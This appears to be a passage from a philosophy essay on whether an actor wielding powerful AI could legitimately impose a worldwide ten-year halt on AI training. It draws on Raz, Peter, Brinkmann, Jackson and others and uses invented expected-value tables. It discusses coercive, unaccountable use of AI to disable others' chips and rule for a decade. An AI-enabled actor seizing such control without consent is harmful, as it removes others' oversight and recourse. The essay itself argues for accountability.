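But people have a great deal of indirect evidence. Goldman explains how this evidence can build up from cases that novices can check. People see that certain practitioners cure patients or repair machines. These practitioners train others, who probably acquire similar skills, and vouch for colleagues they didn't train. Societies have also built institutions that catch mistakes and penalize fraud. The table sets out what a decisive actor would have in place of this evidence and these institutions.

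| What makes reliance on doctors and engineers reasonable | What exists for a decisive AI actor |
|---|---|
| Many similar cases with visible results | None for a worldwide halt, though some for smaller tasks |
| Training by people with proven skill | Training in AI, but not in halting it worldwide or governing the result |
| Licenses that a professional body can withdraw | No body licenses anyone to order a halt |
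| Peer review of methods | Possible if the actor publishes its plan in time |
| Second opinions | Possible if independent experts can see the evidence |
| Courts that can award damages | Courts exist, but the actor may be able to ignore them |
| Investigations after accidents | Possible after a small failure, perhaps not after a large one |
| Freedom to refuse treatment or choose another doctor | None, because the order applies to everyone |

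The actor could allow peer review and second opinions by giving up secrecy, and it could produce some visible results through small voluntary halts. The lack of licenses matters less than it seems to, since a license is only as reliable as the evidence used to grant it. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals have impressive credentials but doubtful expertise. If a government set up a licensing board for decisive AI actors now, the board would have no successful halts to learn from when deciding which applicants are competent.

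An unconscious patient in an ambulance is a harder case for this comparison. She can't check anything, refuse treatment or ask for a second opinion, and the paramedic should treat her at once. But she is still protected, because the paramedic's employer checked his training before the emergency and somebody can investigate him afterwards. The citizens under the actor's order would need similar protection from people who had examined the actor beforehand and could still hold it to account after it acts.

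Doctors and engineers also sometimes do things that nobody has done before. Goldman uses the first moon landing as an example of a success that rightly persuaded ordinary people that the scientists had special knowledge, but it persuaded them afterwards. Before the landing, the engineers had results from earlier flights, the astronauts had volunteered, and a failure would have killed the crew but left everyone else able to find out what went wrong. An actor that halts AI training worldwide would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused to take part.

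## Whether unrecognized legitimacy can guide action

Suppose the actor that orders the ten-year halt meets the normal justification thesis and the independence condition, but nobody has good grounds for thinking so. On Raz's 2006 account, this actor would have no authority, because its subjects can't use it to conform better to their reasons. In the broader literature on political legitimacy, philosophers disagree about whether a right to rule still exists when no one can detect it.

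### Peter's accessibility objection

*The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (Peter 2020) distinguishes three views of what makes a political decision legitimate. On a fact-based view, a decision is legitimate if it is the one supported by the facts about what ought to be done, even if nobody knows those facts. On a belief-based view, it is legitimate if it follows from somebody's sufficiently justified beliefs about those facts. On a will-based view, it is legitimate if it fairly settles conflicts among citizens' wills.

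She objects to the fact-based view with an example that Prendergast (2023) discusses in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*. Parliament makes a haphazard series of decisions that end with the United Kingdom revoking its Article 50 notice to leave the European Union. Leave voters protest. Suppose staying was in fact the right decision. On the fact-based view, the decision was legitimate, although nobody in Parliament, the government or the public was in a position at the time to judge that it was right.

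Peter thinks this view is wrong about what legitimacy is for. Some properties have an orientation function, which means they concern what the world is like. For example, a claim about a dinosaur's color can be true even if nobody ever finds out. Other properties have a settling function, which means they determine what people should believe or how they should act. Peter holds that legitimacy mainly has a settling function, which it can't perform unless at least some citizens, "minimally one", have access to its grounds.

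Peter's requirement would be met if only one citizen, such as the actor's chief scientist, could see why the halt was legitimate, even if nobody at any rival laboratory knew. But the scientist's knowledge would settle the matter only for her and for anyone who had reason to trust her. Peter's argument therefore seems to support a stronger requirement than Peter adopts, that everyone who has to decide whether to obey can learn of the grounds, at least through testimony.

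Peter reads Raz's theory as belief-based, so that an authority is legitimate because it has justified beliefs about which decisions would meet the normal justification thesis. Kirby treats whether Raz's conditions hold as a matter of fact. If Peter is right, an actor that meets the thesis by luck isn't legitimate, and an actor can't be legitimate if nobody, including the actor itself, can detect its legitimacy.

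Prendergast points out that Peter assumes that facts about what people ought to do are independent of anyone's attitudes. If they depend on attitudes instead, the fact-based view may turn into a will-based one. This would weaken the actor's position, because the value of ten years of medical progress would then depend partly on what the people affected care about, which they usually know more about than the actor does.

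### Brinkmann's case for hidden legitimacy

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, begins with a conscript called Anthony, who looks hard for evidence that his country's war is morally justified and finds none. The war is just, but only top politicians and diplomats know why, and they keep the reasons secret. Brinkmann admits that forcing Anthony to fight is troubling, but argues that legitimacy need not be transparent, meaning that people of average mental capacities can't always feasibly find out whether a government or policy has it. By legitimacy he means at least a permission to coerce people.

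His direct argument is short:

1. If an exercise of power is extremely unjust, it is illegitimate.
2. People of average capacities sometimes can't find out that something is extremely unjust.
3. So they sometimes can't find out that an exercise of power is illegitimate.

To show that injustice can be hidden, Brinkmann describes Smith, a talented working-class student of color at a racist and classist college. His tutors are harsher with him than with other students, and his classmates demean him. The dean sees only "tough love" and banter. When Smith drops out, everyone, perhaps including Smith, concludes that he lacked talent. Brinkmann's examples of hidden *extreme* injustice are past societies that relied on slavery and colonial exploitation. Some of their members were in no position to see that this was wrong.

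One might object that extreme injustice is permissible when it prevents something even worse. Brinkmann replies that this exception makes illegitimacy harder to detect, because an observer then has to find out both whether there is an injustice and whether it was necessary. The actor would rely on this exception and claim that the halt was necessary, because it could hardly deny that it was overriding every government on Earth. Whether the halt is necessary depends on what would have happened without it.

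His indirect argument starts from the fact that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticize existing power, as radical feminists and anarchists do. But what people can find out depends on the society they live in. If nearly everyone in a society has absorbed excuses for its economic system, some of them may be unable even to imagine a basic objection to it. If only detectable wrongs counted, nobody could truthfully criticize that system. This argument seems important for the halt because, after one actor had controlled all the most capable AI for ten years, people might regard its rule as natural, and it would still make sense to ask whether they were wrong.

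Brinkmann then asks what Peter means by "settling" what to do. It can't mean that the answer will never change or need rethinking, because legitimate governments can become illegitimate. If it means that people *know* what to do, Peter is assuming what the argument is supposed to prove. It could mean that people's reasons favor one option, but reasons can do that without people knowing it, unless one already believes that all reasons must be accessible. He adds that legitimacy may have several functions, just as university grades both indicate the quality of a student's work and encourage students to learn. Even if one function is the main one, it doesn't follow that legitimacy must have every feature that this function alone would require.

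This is a good answer to Peter's general argument, but a weaker one to Raz, who derives the requirement that subjects be able to know from the claim that authority is a service people use to conform to their reasons. Legitimacy may also have other functions, and a historian might later find it illuminating that the actor had been legitimate all along. But when the order arrives, the rival laboratory needs legitimacy to guide its decision, and it can't base that decision on a fact it has no way to discover.

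### The need for coordinated support

Settling might also mean reaching agreement. The "meta-coordination" argument, which goes back to Allen Buchanan, develops this idea. A legitimate institution must be able to work effectively, which requires moral support from many people. They must all support the same institution, because rival institutions with divided support would get in each other's way. People can give moral support only to what they can see deserves it, so they must be able to recognize legitimacy.

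Brinkmann doubts that effective institutions need this much moral support. Governments also get things done because people fear punishment, act out of habit or benefit from going along. If "effective" instead means achieving deep and lasting social stability, moral support may well be necessary, but then a legitimate government need not always be effective. For example, a government abolishing patriarchy might reasonably accept some loss of stability.

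His reply is convincing for governments, which can usually survive some disobedience. It is less convincing for an actor whose main claim to authority is that it can stop everyone at once. Suppose eight laboratories receive the order and each will obey with an independent probability of 0.9. For any one of them, the chance that the other seven all obey is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. If stopping helps only when everyone stops, a laboratory that obeys is more likely than not to give up its lead for nothing. At 0.99 each, the chance that the other seven obey is about 93 percent. Public evidence that the actor is legitimate could produce that level of confidence, but so could a credible threat. The argument therefore doesn't show that legitimacy has to be recognizable, only that an actor nobody recognizes as legitimate will probably have to rely on threats.

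Someone who still wants legitimacy to be transparent could weaken the requirement, so that legitimacy need only be recognizable to as many people as possible, to morally reasonable people, or to anyone willing to spend years studying the matter. Brinkmann replies that maximizing the number of people would favor crude theories of legitimacy over better ones, and that Smith's tutors and classmates are reasonable people in the ordinary sense. He also points out that knowledge that takes years to acquire can't guide action or help people coordinate.

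### Whether hidden legitimacy can bind

Brinkmann's direct argument shows that *illegitimacy* can be hidden. This is enough for his purpose, because he counts legitimacy as transparent only if people can find out both when it is present and when it is absent. But it doesn't follow that a hidden authority can bind people. Suppose a country's laws take effect only once they are published where everyone can read them, so that no secret law can bind anyone. A forger might still print a fake law that readers couldn't tell from a real one. They would then be unable to discover that it was invalid, even though no valid law could be hidden from them.

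Raz's knowability condition could work in the same way. If evidence of an actor's authority has to be available before it can have that authority, subjects would never be under an authority they had no means of recognizing, but they might still mistake an impostor for one. This view is compatible with everything in Brinkmann's direct argument. The indirect argument doesn't rule it out either, since critics mainly need to be able to call a government illegitimate when few people can see that it is.

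Brinkmann says at the end of his paper that people can be under an authority without knowing it. He imagines a radical feminist government with a right to be obeyed by sexists who deny its right to exist, some of whom may be unable to learn that they are wrong. He thinks this is regrettable but can happen, and sometimes does. In his view, someone who insists that people can have only duties they are able to know about is assuming a general theory of morality that the other side rejects.

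The example is plausible, but it differs from the secret halt in two ways. First, other citizens can recognize the feminist government's authority, so its legitimacy isn't hidden from everybody. Second, the sexists fail to recognize it because of their own prejudice, whereas the laboratory can't recognize the actor's legitimacy because the actor has withheld the evidence. It seems much less reasonable for the actor to demand obedience from people it has deliberately kept from knowing why they should obey.

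Even if unrecognized authority can create duties, a laboratory that investigated honestly and then refused to obey would presumably have an excellent excuse. The actor might then be right that the laboratory had broken a duty, yet not be justified in punishing it.

### The doctor and the three drugs

Behind this dispute is a more general one between what Brinkmann calls perspectivists, who think that what people ought to do depends on their beliefs, knowledge or evidence, and objectivists, who deny it. A well-known case from Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, illustrates the general dispute. It involves a doctor and a patient, whom Feldman calls Dr. Jill and John when retelling it.

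Jill can give John one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his illness without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose B is the cure. Giving him B would have the best result, but Jill would be reckless to do it. She should give him A, even though she knows that A isn't the best drug.

Suppose relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and death −1,000. If Jill thinks B is equally likely to cure or kill him, its expected value is −450. She should prefer B to A only if she is more than about 98 percent sure that it is the cure. If she gave him B on a hunch and he recovered, his recovery wouldn't show that she had chosen well.

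The actor may be in a similar position. The next table gives invented values for three options, depending on whether the actor's assessment of the danger, its AI and the use of the ten years is sound.

| Option | If the assessment is sound | If it is unsound | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the halt | 100 | −400 | −150 |
| Carry on as before | −400 | 100 | −150 |
| Publish the evidence and negotiate | 60 | 60 | 60 |

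Some other option is always better than negotiating, but the actor may not know which one. Negotiating is therefore its best choice unless it is more than 92 percent sure that its assessment is sound or more than 92 percent sure that it isn't. This means the actor could be wrong to impose the halt even if the halt is what the world needs.

Yudkowsky would presumably object to the last row. In his view, restraint and partial measures bring only a short delay, so no option corresponds to the safe drug in Jackson's case. If negotiating is worth −300 when the assessment is sound, the actor should impose the halt once it is more than about 53 percent sure of the assessment. Jackson's case therefore supports caution only to the extent that a cautious option exists, and Yudkowsky and Critch disagree largely about whether one does.

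Choosing by expected value is also hard. Some utilitarians turned to it because critics had said that nobody can work out which act will actually have the best results, but Feldman argues that this is a poor reply. In Jill's case the probabilities and values are given, but the actor would have to estimate them for every option, which may be as hard as predicting what will happen.

The laboratory has to choose on its own evidence, which may be very different from the actor's. Suppose the actor's files justify it in being 95 percent sure of its assessment, while the laboratory, which hasn't seen them, is justified in being only 30 percent sure. Given the values in the table, the actor should impose the halt and the laboratory should press for negotiations instead, and both are being reasonable. Sharing the files might resolve the conflict, and an actor that refuses to share them can't fairly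 describe the laboratory's resistance as a failure to respond to reason.

### Stopping people without directing them

An actor that can't get people to recognize its authority might decide that it doesn't need authority. If its AI can disable the chips used for frontier training, it can stop the training without anyone's obedience. It would be giving no directive, so it would exercise no authority in Raz's sense. Disabling the chips might be permissible or impermissible, but the laboratory using them would not have to decide whether to obey.

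Threats are less simple, because they come with an order. As Kirby points out, threats and manipulation can make even animals conform to reasons. A fence may keep a horse off a dangerous road without having any authority over it. A laboratory that stops training only out of fear may likewise be doing what it has reason to do. But the normal justification thesis is about *accepting* directives as binding, and a threat's success is not evidence that the laboratory would do well to accept the actor's directives in general.

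*Against Deference to Authority* argues that a tyrant who coordinates people through harsh punishment gains no authority by doing so, even if some of that coordination benefits those people. On this view, a legitimate state must both coordinate its citizens and have better judgment than they do, and a state without better judgment is "a blunt coercive instrument".

Force therefore has to be justified in some other way, and the obvious comparison is with defending other people. If someone is about to light a fuse in a crowded building, a stranger may knock the match out of his hand without having any right to command him. But the stranger should have good reason to think that the fuse is real, that nothing gentler would work, and that the blow won't do more harm than it prevents. The actor would need equally good reasons for its beliefs about the danger from AI, the prospects of negotiation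 and the effects of disabling the chips, so it would still have to assess itself if it used force. Force also removes a safeguard. Some laboratories may refuse an order based on poor evidence and so limit the damage, but they can't refuse to have their chips disabled.

It would also be hard to carry out a ten-year halt by force alone. Disabling the chips might take an afternoon, but the actor would then have to tell factories not to build replacements, tell governments which research they may fund, and decide what to do about hospitals that relied on the disabled machines. This amounts to ruling. Brinkmann's idea of legitimacy as a permission to coerce applies to organized power exercised systematically over time, so it fits the ten years of enforcement much better than the initial disabling of the chips.

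### Vindication by later success

An actor without recognized authority could hope that success would justify its actions. Bernard Williams discussed this kind of justification in his essay "Moral Luck", using the example of a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art on a distant island. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, and that the painter couldn't know beforehand whether he would succeed. The way he fails also matters. If an injury on the journey stops him from painting, he never finds out whether he was right about his gift, but if he reaches the island, paints and turns out to have no talent, the failure of his project shows that he was wrong.

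Williams accepted that even a successful painter might have no justification to offer the people he wronged. The same seems true of the halt. A family whose daughter died of a disease that AI research would have cured may still have a complaint even if the halt saved the world, particularly if nobody had told them why they had to bear that loss.

The painter can point to his pictures, but the actor's success might be invisible, and ten years without catastrophe could even be slight evidence that the halt wasn't needed. Suppose people think it equally likely that the world was dangerous or fairly safe. In a dangerous world, the halt has a 0.9 probability of preventing catastrophe for ten years. In a fairly safe world, the probability of a decade without catastrophe is 0.99 whatever anyone does. If no catastrophe occurs, people should lower their probability that the world was dangerous from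 50 to about 48 percent.

Better evidence might turn up during the halt. Researchers could study the systems whose training the actor had interrupted and find out whether they had been about to become uncontrollable or had been harmless. To make this possible, the actor would have to preserve those systems and its own records before it acted. It would also have to publish what would count as failure, and give people it couldn't dismiss the power to decide whether it had failed. Otherwise it would be judged by a society that had spent ten years under its control, and Brinkmann's historical examples show how easily people can miss an injustice they grew up with.

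Even a fair verdict would come too late to guide anyone on the day of the order. It also wouldn't show that the actor had authority then, since Peter's panicking flight attendant got everyone off the plane and still had no authority. But preparing for an honest verdict gives the actor a reason to be careful and its subjects some protection. Vindication is better understood as a way of holding the actor responsible than as a substitute for knowing beforehand.

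### Deference that subjects can withdraw

Perhaps the laboratory could give the order considerable weight but reserve the right to refuse, and need not treat the order as replacing its own judgment. Raz's claim that authority *excludes* some of a subject's reasons has many critics. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* mentions Noam Gur, who thinks it unreasonable to exclude valid reasons completely.

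In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley compares the habit of obedience he proposes to commuting. Commuters take the same route every day without thinking, but they reconsider if they see construction ahead. In one example, a government has sensibly divided the country into districts during a pandemic and restricted travel between them. A man's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a district boundary. The man is not an expert on epidemics, but he can see that the general rule fits his case badly, which Quigley calls accidental expertise.

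Raz allowed that people may disregard an authority's order if it is so clearly mistaken that they needn't deliberate about it. Quigley thinks Raz overlooked orders that are merely suspicious, where the sensible response is to think hard about all the relevant reasons. People may still distrust their own conclusions. Someone who is 51 percent sure that the state is wrong should probably obey it anyway, and might decide to disobey only when she is more than 75 percent sure. The right threshold depends on the stakes and on how good her judgment is.

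Almost anyone would be suspicious of an order from a private developer to stop all frontier training for ten years. Every laboratory would start deliberating, and once it did, Quigley's theory would exclude none of its reasons. It is also unclear whether the actor deserves the benefit of the doubt that people give a decent state, which has usually earned it by being right before. The same difficulty affects Raz's view. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, describes it as one of several theories on which people should use an imperfect way of making decisions because it gives the best results "in the long run". With a single order, there are no other orders whose good results could make up for its mistakes.

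Defeasible deference could still make a halt less dangerous. Suppose the actor doesn't know that a laboratory's hardware also runs the control system for a regional power grid. If the laboratory treated the order to halt as final, it would switch off the hardware and cause a blackout. If it could object, it might keep that one system running and stop everything else. Before acting, the actor would have to state its reasons, give laboratories enough time to examine them, and set up a quick way to grant exceptions. It would also have to accept that some laboratories might refuse altogether. These concessions would be a serious drawback, because rivals could use the delay to race ahead and each exception would make the other laboratories less certain that everyone was stopping. Quigley expects a general habit of obedience, along with fear of punishment, to keep people coordinated under an ordinary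 state, but the actor could rely only on fear.

### Accountability where expertise runs out

*Truth and Uncertainty in Political Justification* (Peter 2020) offers a way to establish authority when nobody can show that they know best. Peter notes that political decisions are usually made under substantial uncertainty about what is right. It would be absurd if no government could be legitimate under such uncertainty. In her example, two people in a conflict don't know which of them, if either, is right. They can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result, even if neither believes the arbitrator will find the correct answer. Peter thinks political institutions can be legitimate on a similar basis, because citizens are accountable to one another for following procedures they share.

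Peter's 2020 article combines this with the belief-based view. If someone identifiable has sufficiently justified beliefs about what should be done, those beliefs take priority. For instance, officials shouldn't separate children from their parents at a border just because enough citizens want them to. If nobody identifiable has such beliefs, legitimate decisions have to reconcile people's conflicting wills. Her later book also makes legitimacy depend on how decision-makers respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do.

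Peter gives priority to justified beliefs, so a defender of the actor would argue that it shouldn't have to wait for a vote if AI will otherwise kill everyone. This argument works only if the actor's beliefs are good enough to settle the matter, and well-informed people contest them. On Peter's view, the actor can't dismiss their objections by declaring itself the expert. Other people still have to consider strong evidence of danger, even if they would prefer to keep training AI, and a procedure that excluded the actor's evidence would also lose legitimacy.

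For the halt, mutual accountability would require giving the laboratories and governments that had to obey a share in deciding who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long. They would also need a body that could hear complaints and end the halt. A promise to explain everything afterwards would fall far short of this. Permission from the actor's own government wouldn't be enough either, because a laboratory in Lyon isn't accountable to American voters. An actor that met these demands would be an agency acting with others' agreement, so it would no longer be a decisive AI actor.

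States may need years to negotiate a treaty, and the leading developer may have only months, so states could agree now on who may order an emergency halt and what evidence would be sufficient. They could do this without knowing when they might need a halt, just as people can appoint an arbitrator before they have anything to dispute. The order itself could then come quickly, and even as a surprise, because its subjects would already know who was entitled to give it. Critch's worry about racing would also apply less to countries that had helped write the rules, although a country that refused to sign would still have reason to race. If a large country stayed out, the agency would have authority over the countries that had joined and would have to decide whether it could justify using force against the one that hadn't.
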